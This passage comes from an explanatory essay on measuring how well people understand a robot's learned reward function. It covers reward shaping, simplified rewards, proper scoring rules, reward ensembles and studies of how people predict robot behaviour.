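| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training examples had the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have used the distance. The two match in front of the face, but the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth, so the network gave an even higher reward for moving the spoon behind the person's head.

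"The robot tries to bring the spoon close to the mouth" therefore describes the reward well in front of the face but badly behind it. Someone who believes it would do very well on a test made from the training examples but badly on one that included behaviour under the learned reward, because maximising that reward takes the robot out of the region where the description works. A study needs to state which region its answer key covers.

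A robot's good behaviour can hide flaws in its learned reward function. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a learned reward function could train a new policy from scratch. The researchers first trained a reward function and a policy together in the usual way, with people or a program comparing the policy's latest attempts. They then froze the reward function and used it to train new policies. In a simulated running task, giving the original policy more training between rounds of comparisons improved that policy but made the new policies worse. The researchers suspect that the comparisons came to include mostly good running, so the reward function learned little about how to progress from a clumsy start.

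In a simpler experiment, an agent moved between two connected rooms, and the true reward was for staying in the inside room. The original policy mostly stayed there, so the comparisons contained little about the outside room. Some of the learned networks gave very high rewards to places outside for no good reason. Among new policies trained on a single network, almost as many did much worse than the original policy as did much better. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, these mistaken rewards shrank and every new policy did at least as well as the original.

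Someone who watches the original policy will reasonably conclude that the robot is rewarded for staying inside. If the network has a false peak in the outside room, this belief is right about what the robot does now but wrong about what would maximise its reward. The observer could not have discovered the peak from what they saw, and it might disappear if the researchers retrained the network.

This particular network still outputs a definite reward for every place in the outside room, so people's beliefs can be scored against it. But those rewards may not reflect anything the robot learned from its teacher. A researcher can check by retraining the network several times on the same data and repeating the intervention. If the copies disagree even about the sign of an effect, it makes little sense to mark a person down for getting that effect wrong. The outside room may still belong in a safety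 test if the robot could end up there, because the robot will act on the network it has.

### Rewriting the reward in its simplest form

A network's reward can depend strongly on where people are without that dependence affecting the robot's route. Suppose the network gives +1 for every metre the robot moves away from a person and −1 for every metre it moves closer. A surrogate fitted to single moves would have a large weight on moving away from people. An intervention would also show an effect, because moving the person from in front of the robot to behind it changes the reward for the same one-metre step from −1 to +1.

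But this is potential shaping, with distance to the person as the potential. Like Dev's bonus, it cancels out between routes with the same start and end if later rewards count in full. Moving the person may change the returns of these routes, but it changes them all by the same amount. The researcher should therefore measure how an intervention changes the *difference* in return between two routes, or remove the shaping first.

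Jenner and Gleave propose searching through all the reward functions equivalent to the learned one and describing the simplest:

r′ = the function r̂ with the lowest J(r̂), among all r̂ equivalent to r

Jenner and Gleave count two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by potential shaping. To find an equivalent reward that is easier to read, they represent the potential with a second neural network and train it to reduce J, a measure that is low for rewards people find easy to read. One version of J is the average size of the reward, which is lower for functions that are zero almost everywhere. Another is the average change in reward from one move to the next, which is lower for smooth functions. Unlike a typical surrogate, the resulting reward has the same optimal behaviour as the original.

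The method worked well when Jenner and Gleave disguised a simple reward. On a ten-by-ten grid, they hid a reward of 1 for reaching a goal under several kinds of shaping, including random shaping, and recovered something close to the original. A reward learned from comparisons on the grid, however, still looked very noisy after simplification, and one learned from demonstrations differed even more from the true reward. In a task where a car has to get up a hill, simplifying the learned rewards made them easier to read, but they were still noisy. Jenner and Gleave think the remaining noise probably reflects real errors in the network.

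Even the simplest equivalent of a real learned reward may therefore be too messy to show whether it contains "keep away from people". Researchers would then also need a surrogate or an intervention, but they would no longer mistake shaping for a concern about people.

Another difficulty is that the simplest version depends on the cost used to measure simplicity. The delivery robot's reward gives −1 for every step. Dev's version gives 0 for a step nearer the destination and −2 for a step away. If steps in the two directions are equally common, the average size of the reward is 1 for both versions. Jenner and Gleave also use log(1 + |r|) as a cost. Its average is 0.69 for the robot's version and 0.55 for Dev's, so Dev's counts as simpler. In an answer key based on this cost, the robot would lose nothing by stepping towards its destination, whereas it loses 1 under the original reward. Jenner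 and Gleave suggest computing several simple versions and showing them all. A scorer could do this too and accept any answer that is true of at least one, but this would still leave out equivalent rewards that aren't the simplest under any of the chosen costs.

### Leaving the features out

The researcher can avoid these choices by scoring only people's predictions of which options the network rewards more or how the robot will behave, since neither kind of prediction requires named features.

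Suppose Eva thinks the kitchen robot avoids people and ignores the stove, while Farid thinks it avoids the stove and ignores people. The table shows how often each would pick the moment with the higher reward in a pair. It leaves out pairs with equal rewards and gives half a mark when a person's belief implies a tie.

| Source of the pairs | Eva | Farid |
|---|---|---|
| Training moments | 100% | 100% |
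| Later moments | 76% | 92% |
| All six kinds of pair equally often | 33% | 83% |

We can't distinguish the two using pairs from training, and Eva's score falls by two thirds when the pairs change. So correlated features are still a problem when we leave out the features, because the score depends on which pairs we choose. A pair of videos that differ only in how close the robot gets to a person would test Eva's belief directly, but creating such a pair is again an intervention.

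You also can't tell from a feature-free score what someone has misunderstood. If Eva gets a quarter of the pairs wrong, her teacher has to look at which pairs she missed to discover that she has confused the person with the stove.

People may do badly on such tests because they assume that the robot judges behaviour as they do. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared human evaluators with three reward models that use a written instruction to score videos of robots. For picking up and placing objects, the models ranked 72 to 77 percent of pairs of videos the same way as the evaluators. For using tools, they matched on only 52 to 62 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent. In another test, a robot had to lift a lid without touching a bowl. It knocked the lid into the bowl, and all three models still gave high rewards.

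The study was meant to find faults in the models, but its results are also a useful baseline for scoring beliefs. A person who shares the evaluators' taste and assumes the model does too would score about 75 percent on picking and placing without knowing anything about the model. On tool use, they would score little better than chance.

### Concepts that only one side has

The surrogate and the intervention both assume that the person's concept means something to the robot. Bobu and colleagues propose a way to measure how far this is true. Let φ_R be the robot's internal description of a situation, such as the activity of one layer of its network, and φ_H the person's. The error in translating one into the other is

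smallest possible sum of ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² over many situations

where F is a table of weights that turns the robot's numbers into the person's. Their full measure also penalises large descriptions, since these leave more room for irrelevant features. To apply the first part to the kitchen robot, a researcher could label a few hundred images with the distance to the nearest person and check how well a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers reproduces the labels on new images.

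If the translation works, the network has information about people, but its reward may not use it. The information could still be there in a more complicated form even if the translation fails. The check is most useful for interpreting wrong answers. If the network has no usable information about people, someone who says the robot keeps away from people has probably attributed a human concept to the network, and the lesson should explain what the network responds to instead.

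Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, add another possible mismatch. They assume that people think about behaviour in terms of features. A person's *ontology*, in their terminology, is the rule that gives the true strength of each feature in a trajectory. The value the person assigns to the trajectory is a weighted sum of these strengths, like the delivery robot's reward.

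But people judge what they see by the strengths they *believe* the features have. In one of the paper's examples, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had succeeded.

In a test of reward beliefs, a person may know that a network rewards grasping and still predict the wrong score for a video because they misjudge whether the hand has grasped the ball. Asking "Did the robot grasp the ball?" before "How would the network score this?" separates this mistake from a wrong belief about what the network rewards.

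Lang and Forré point out that nobody has a full list of the features a person uses. They prove that a model with different features can replace the person's own model if a linear translation between the two sets of features fits the person's beliefs about what they observed. They suggest building such a model from a large pretrained network. Their work is theoretical and is meant for interpreting human feedback, but it gives some hope that a scorer won't need to know a person's exact concepts.

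A learned reward can also depend on features that people wouldn't think of. In the itch-scratching task, the network that Tien and colleagues trained gave extra reward for moving two particular arm joints, so the robot whirled the end of its arm in a circle. Participants are unlikely to suggest the movement of those joints as part of the robot's goal. A questionnaire with a fixed list of sensible features would miss it, but participants asked to describe the goal in their own words might at least say that the robot likes spinning.

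Researchers who study language models have tried to name a reward model's features after training. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activity into many separate features. GPT-4o then reads the texts that activate each feature and describes what they have in common, such as ethical considerations. These descriptions could supply vocabulary for an answer key, but a description based on examples has the same weakness as a surrogate. If the texts about ethics are also unusually polite, the name may be wrong because the feature may track politeness instead.

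Another approach is to build the reward from named concepts. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) describes a reward model that first rates concepts such as helpfulness and correctness, then computes its reward from those ratings. For a kitchen robot built this way, the statement about people would again have a definite answer in the weights, as long as the part of the network that detects people works. However, the list of concepts may be incomplete. *Concept frustration* (2026) divides the concepts behind an outcome into known and unknown ones, and a model built only from the known ones cannot represent the rest.

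### Where recent robot studies get their features

Some robots already tell people which feature they are unsure about. In Merker and colleagues' study with the coffee cup and the laptop, the robot said, for example, that it was uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop. It could say this only because the researchers had written a feature called "distance to the laptop" in advance. They defined four features for the task and added four irrelevant ones, such as the distance to an apple. A language model then picked out the features that a typical person would consider necessary. Among these, the robot looked for features that varied a lot between demonstrations, a sign that the teacher might not have been paying attention to them.

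The user study had 12 participants and didn't test this detection. The explanation always named the right feature, so that the researchers could measure how much a correct explanation helps. The learned reward improved slightly when people gave new demonstrations after an explanation, and got slightly worse when they had no guidance or had only watched the robot perform the task.

A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), has the robot ask people to choose between two behaviours while telling them which feature to focus on. The method assumes that a list of features is available. According to the paper, features can be written by hand, learned from data or extracted from a language model. Its user study, also with 12 people, gave the robot the correct division of features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. Both the explanations and the better-chosen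 questions improved the learned reward.

In both studies, the reward is a weighted sum of the listed features, so the sign of one weight determines whether "the robot cares about keeping away from people" is true. But even here the statement is broader than the "human" feature, which is the horizontal distance between the person and the end of the robot's arm. A robot with a large weight on this feature could still brush someone with its elbow, so a participant who took the statement literally would be wrong about what the robot avoids.

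A robot with a neural reward could offer similar explanations, but researchers would first have to check that the reward uses the features named in them. For distance to people, they could write the same distance function by hand, move a simulated person through a range of positions, and check that the network's ranking of routes changes consistently. If it doesn't, an explanation that mentions distance to people would teach participants a feature that the reward doesn't use.

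## What if the belief, or the robot's own estimate, is uncertain?

Grace has watched the delivery robot a few times and thinks that a patch of mud is as bad for it as 2.5 to 5 steps. Under the scores described so far, she would have to pick one number. If she picks 3, she scores as well as someone who is certain of 3, and if she picks 5, she scores as badly as someone who has ruled out every lower number. The robot can also be uncertain, because its training may leave several reward functions possible.

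### A belief as a spread of possible weights

Lee and colleagues model a learner's belief as a region on a sphere. Each point on the sphere is a weight vector of length 1, so Ana's belief and the robot's reward fall on the same point. For a learner who knows nothing, the region is the whole sphere, and each half-space inequality from a demonstration rules out half of the sphere.

This fails when a learner contradicts the model. Suppose the mud penalty could be 1, 2.5, 3, 3.5 or 5 steps. In the demonstration, the robot makes a two-step detour around the mud, which rules out 1. The learner then takes a test on a similar map and sends the robot through the mud, which makes sense only if the penalty is below 2. That answer rules out the other four values, so no candidates are left.

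In their 2024 study of teaching with tests and feedback, Lee and colleagues replaced the region with a *particle filter*, a set of candidate weight lists (particles) that each hold a share of the probability. A demonstration or a wrong test answer still divides the sphere in two, but particles on the wrong side lose probability instead of disappearing, and they lose exponentially more the further they are from the boundary. If each violation simply cut a particle's share to a quarter of its value, the demonstration in the example would leave the penalty of 1 with about 6 percent and each of the others with about 24 percent. The learner's wrong answer would then bring all five back to 20 percent.

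In this example, the learner produced only the test answer. The update after the demonstration is a guess about what the learner took from it. It assumes that people reason by inverse reinforcement learning and know everything about the task except the weights. Narayan distinguishes the "expected" constraints from demonstrations and the "actual" constraints from tests. A researcher scoring learners with such a filter should probably run it on their test answers alone, because otherwise the score will partly reflect what the demonstrations were expected to teach.

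The spread of the particles is ambiguous too. Each particle is one belief the learner might hold, so a wide cloud can mean that the learner is unsure or that the researcher doesn't know what the learner thinks. After only two test answers, the filter may make someone convinced that the penalty is 5 look uncertain. To find out how unsure people are, researchers have to ask them. In the 2022 study by Lee and colleagues, people were less confident on maps where fewer of the plausible weightings led to the right path (the rank correlation between difficulty and confidence was −0.36). Their ratings therefore seem to carry some information about doubt, although it may also have been harder to plan a path on those maps.

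### Two scores for a range

Suppose Grace gives equal chances to mud penalties of 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 5 steps, while Hugo gives equal chances to 3 and 0.5. One way to score them is to add up the probability each assigns to penalties in the correct equivalence class. Two of the three maps used earlier have one patch of mud, with detours that add two and four steps, and the third has three patches and a detour that adds eight. Any penalty between 2.67 and 4 steps gives the right route on all three maps, so Grace and Hugo both score 50 percent.

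Expected regret also takes account of how bad the wrong half of a belief is:

expected regret = P(R₁) × regret(R₁) + P(R₂) × regret(R₂) + …

Here P(R₁) is the probability the person gives to reward function R₁, and regret(R₁) is the regret of acting optimally under R₁. Acting on a penalty of 2.5 or 5 gets one map wrong and loses 1, while acting on a penalty of 0.5 gets two maps wrong and loses 2. Grace's expected regret over the three maps is therefore 0.5, and Hugo's is 1.

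The regret of a person's single best guess can be quite different. If Grace weighed up her four penalties to draw one route per map, she would act on their average, 3.5, and get every map right. Hugo would act on his average, 1.75, sending the robot through the mud every time and losing 2.

### Scores that reward honesty

Both of these scores encourage people to exaggerate their confidence. Someone who is 70 percent sure of one class and 30 percent sure of another can expect an honest report to put an average of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent on the right class. They can expect 70 percent if they claim to be certain of the more likely class.

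Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, used a score with a similar weakness. They taught people how a simulated car drives, then asked them to pick its trajectory from four options and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. The rating counted as positive if the choice was right and negative if it was wrong. To maximize their expected score, anyone more than 50 percent sure should say 7 and anyone less sure should say 1. Participants who don't know the formula have no reason to adjust their ratings to it, but it still ranks people who exaggerate above equally knowledgeable people who don't.

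A *proper scoring rule* gives people their best expected score when they report what they believe. The learned reward is fixed, so the expectation is over the person's own uncertainty about it. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to meteorology, where researchers wanted a score that forecasters couldn't improve by being dishonest. A rule is *strictly* proper if only honest reports achieve the best expected score. Strictness matters because a rule that gives everybody zero is also proper, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes.

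Two strictly proper rules are in common use. Both are penalties, so lower is better:

logarithmic penalty = −log(probability given to the true answer)

quadratic penalty = (q₁ − t₁)² + (q₂ − t₂)² + … + (qₙ − tₙ)²

Here q₁ is the probability the person gives to the first answer, and t₁ is 1 if that answer is true and 0 if it isn't. Under the quadratic rule, the person who is 70 percent sure has an expected penalty of 0.42 for an honest report and 0.60 for claiming certainty. Under the logarithmic rule (with natural logarithms), an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.61, while claiming certainty risks an infinite one.

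The two rules can rank people differently. Suppose one person gives 99 percent to the right route on nine maps but only 1 percent on the tenth, and another gives 65 percent to the right route on all ten. The first person does better under the quadratic rule, with an average penalty of 0.20 against 0.25, but worse under the logarithmic rule, with 0.47 against 0.43. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that such differences persist even with unlimited data, and that the choice of rule should suit the application. For people who work next to a robot, one confident mistake may be worse than general vagueness, which favours the logarithmic rule. But people often write 0 or 100 percent when they mean "nearly", and one such answer can ruin a logarithmic score, whereas the quadratic penalty never exceeds 2.

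### What to put the probabilities on

A proper scoring rule can still penalise people for harmless doubts. Ines is sure of the proportions of the delivery robot's weights, but can't tell whether the weights are −3, 3.5 and −1 or twice that. She gives each possibility 50 percent. Jonas gives 80 percent to the robot's exact weights and 20 percent to a version with a mud penalty of 5.

| | Logarithmic, raw weights | Quadratic, raw weights | Logarithmic, classes | Quadratic, classes |
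|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Jonas | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

Jonas scores better than Ines on raw weights, although only his doubt could lead to a wrong prediction. Ines has a perfect score on equivalence classes, because both of her possibilities belong to the same class. Fixing the length of the weight vector at 1 would also solve her problem, but it wouldn't help someone who is unsure whether the robot gets Dev's progress bonus.

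*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* makes the same argument about robots that ask people questions. A robot that tries to reduce its uncertainty about every weight wastes questions on weights that affect few behaviours. The paper's method instead looks for questions whose answers will leave candidate reward functions that match in the ways the designer cares about, such as how they rank trajectories. It did up to 85 percent better than the standard method at learning rewards that transfer to new settings.

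Most participants can say how likely the robot is to go around some mud, though few could list equivalence classes. Their answers can then be scored against the robot's best route. Grace would say 100 percent for the map with the two-step detour, 25 percent for the four-step detour and 75 percent for the three patches. Her quadratic penalties are 0, 0.125 and 0.125. Ben, who is certain that the mud penalty is 2.1, gets quadratic penalties of 0, 0 and 2.

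Asking about routes also helps with people who offer a range but no probabilities. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) explains that standard scoring rules need precise probabilities, and "between two and four steps" doesn't include any. The researcher could spread the probability evenly, but the result depends on how. Spreading it evenly over penalties puts half of it below 3, while spreading it evenly over the surface of the sphere puts 65 percent there, because the same change in the penalty covers a larger angle when the penalty is small.

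### When the robot hasn't made up its mind

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir) showed how to combine prior knowledge with evidence from behaviour into a *posterior*, a probability distribution over reward functions. A robot that learns with neural networks can instead use an *ensemble*, several networks trained for the same job, like the five that McKinney and colleagues averaged. Neither method gives a single learned reward to look up.

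Suppose the coffee-carrying robot has ten networks. All ten subtract 1 for every second the delivery takes. Five also subtract 6 for passing near a laptop, and the other five ignore laptops. The average laptop penalty is 3, which isn't the penalty in any network. The table shows the best route on two tabletops where the robot could avoid the laptop by taking longer.

| Reward | Detour adds 2 seconds | Detour adds 4 seconds |
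|---|---|---|
| Networks that penalise laptops | Goes round | Goes round |
| Networks that ignore laptops | Passes the laptop | Passes the laptop |
| Mean of all ten | Goes round | Passes the laptop |

The mean reward may still be the right answer key, even though it too matches no member of the ensemble in its behaviour. If the robot picks the route with the highest average return across its networks, it picks the best route under the mean reward, because averaging the returns gives the same result as averaging the rewards. Merker and colleagues used the posterior mean this way to rank trajectories. A cautious robot that plans for whichever network gives the lowest return would go round the laptop both times, so the scorer needs to know how the robot turns its estimates into actions.

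The mean also depends on the scale of each network's rewards. If the five networks that ignore laptops tripled all their rewards, each would produce the same behavior as before. But the average reward for a second would become −2, making the laptop only as bad as 1.5 seconds, and passing it would have the higher mean reward on both tables. A scorer should therefore use the robot's scaling.

Scoring against the most probable reward avoids this impossible compromise, but adding an eleventh network would be enough to decide the answer. The most probable reward can also misrepresent the majority. If four networks have a laptop penalty of exactly 0 and six have penalties of 5.1, 5.4, 5.6 and so on, the most common value is 0, even though most networks avoid laptops. Counting equivalence classes instead of exact weights fixes this second problem.

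The third option is to treat the robot's uncertainty as part of the truth and score the person's forecast against the whole distribution. The scorer treats a randomly drawn network as the right answer and calculates how far the forecast's average scoring penalty exceeds the lowest possible average. For the quadratic rule, this excess is the sum of the squared differences between the person's probability for each answer and the share of networks that give it. The table does this for possible penalties of 6, 3 and 0.

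| What the person believes | Error against the mean penalty | Extra quadratic penalty against the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty is 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| The penalty is 0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| The penalty is 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| The robot is split between 6 and 0 | 0 (on average) | 0 |

Someone who believes the robot has settled on a moderate penalty gets full marks when scored against the mean and the worst mark when scored against the ensemble. They will correctly predict what a robot that averages does on both tables. But they don't realize the robot is uncertain, so as a teacher they have no reason to give a demonstration near a laptop, which might settle which half of the ensemble is right.

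A mean of zero can be even more misleading. Before it asks its questions, the robot in Merker and colleagues' study gives a mean weight of zero both to an apple that is irrelevant to the task and to the distance to a person, which its teacher covered poorly. The distribution is narrow for the apple but flat for the distance to the person. The mean is therefore equally consistent with "The robot doesn't care how close it gets to people" and "The robot hasn't learned whether to care", but only the second is true.

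A questionnaire may also fail to distinguish the person's uncertainty from the robot's. Someone who knows that the ensemble is split evenly and someone who has no idea may both answer "50 percent" when asked whether the robot avoids laptops. Asking how many of the ten networks avoid laptops would distinguish them, as long as people can assign a probability to each possible number. The person who knows about the split would put nearly all the probability on five, while the other would spread it widely.

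### Do people think in rewards at all?

Scoring a range still assumes that the person has some belief about the reward, however vague. Huang and colleagues also assumed this when they chose examples of the car's driving by modelling how people would infer its reward from them. One model assumed perfect inference, and others allowed for errors, such as confusing trajectories that look alike. In their first study, each of six groups saw examples chosen by a different model, and 161 of the 191 participants passed an attention check. Examples from the best model that allowed for errors led to higher scores than those from the perfect-inference model (p = 0.025), but in a follow-up they didn't lead to significantly higher scores than eight random examples (p = 0.23).

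Whether people had seen the car perform the manoeuvre being tested mattered more. People who had seen it merge in front of another car but never behind one were worse at predicting a merge behind than people who had seen neither. Huang and colleagues counted the helpful examples for each test, with a negative count when people had seen only the opposite manoeuvre. This count had a correlation of 0.83 with groups' average scores, compared with 0.03 for the total number of examples. In a further experiment, examples that came from the best model and also covered every manoeuvre beat the random ones, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.049).

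Huang and colleagues concluded that inferring an objective doesn't fully describe how people extrapolate from a robot's behaviour. People may also copy what they have seen, or first guess the type of manoeuvre and then fill in the details. The evidence isn't decisive, though. Someone who has only seen the delivery robot go round mud might expect it always to do so, either because they inferred an enormous penalty for mud or because they are copying the demonstrations.

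Asking people how they made their predictions gives more direct evidence. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019), 147 people saw examples of a program's decisions and predicted nine more. Some predicted which drugs a program would give to a simulated HIV patient, with the names disguised. In this group, 78 percent described matching new cases to similar examples, and only one person described reasoning about what the treatment was for. The group also predicted better from examples chosen for imitators (45 percent correct) than from examples chosen for people who infer rewards (33 percent).

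The others predicted moves on a grid of coloured tiles. Of these, 27 percent described reasoning from rewards, 15 percent described imitation, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. Those who reasoned from rewards got 66 percent of the moves right, compared with 27 percent for the imitators and 20 percent expected from guessing. A method of scoring beliefs could therefore suit one task and not another. Lage and colleagues suspect that people imitate more in unfamiliar settings.

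Narayan's study of the package-carrying and skateboarding robots, dated May 2025 and posted in August 2026, collected explanations during the lesson. Of the 39 participants, 25 had to explain their predictions, and some of those 25 also had to correct a wrong route. Two coders sorted the 363 explanations into five types. They agreed on 78 percent of the 72 explanations that both coded (kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.63).

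| Most common type of explanation | Participants |
|---|---|
| Rewards and trade-offs | 15 |
| Restating the task or its instructions | 4 |
| Saying how confused or confident they felt | 3 |
| Copying earlier examples | 2 |
| Other | 1 |

The 15 participants who reasoned from rewards generally predicted best on both tests, although the one person in the "other" group beat them on some measures. One participant wrote of "testing my theory of green's value", where green was the disguised charging station. Two imitators are too few to show much about how well imitation works. The study also can't show that reasoning from rewards caused the better predictions, since people who found the task easy may also have found it easier to explain. But the results suggest that many people think about rewards when a task has a few visible features and clear trade-offs.

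A score at the reward level can be misleading for people who have no belief about the reward. Suppose Kai remembers that the delivery robot goes round single patches of mud but has never wondered why. If asked how many steps a patch is worth, Kai will probably give a number, such as four. Comparing that answer with the robot's value of three scores a belief that the question created. A particle filter does something similar without asking Kai anything, because it turns the routes Kai remembers into a region of reward weights.

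A researcher can look for people like Kai with maps that resemble the demonstrations but have different trade-offs. For example, a wall might lengthen a familiar detour from two steps to four, while an unfamiliar-looking map keeps the detour at two. If Kai's predictions depend on how the map looks instead of the length of the detour, no set of weights will explain them, and the researcher can only score the predictions themselves. Collecting the predictions before asking about weights would also help, since someone who has just invented a penalty of four steps may start using it to make predictions.
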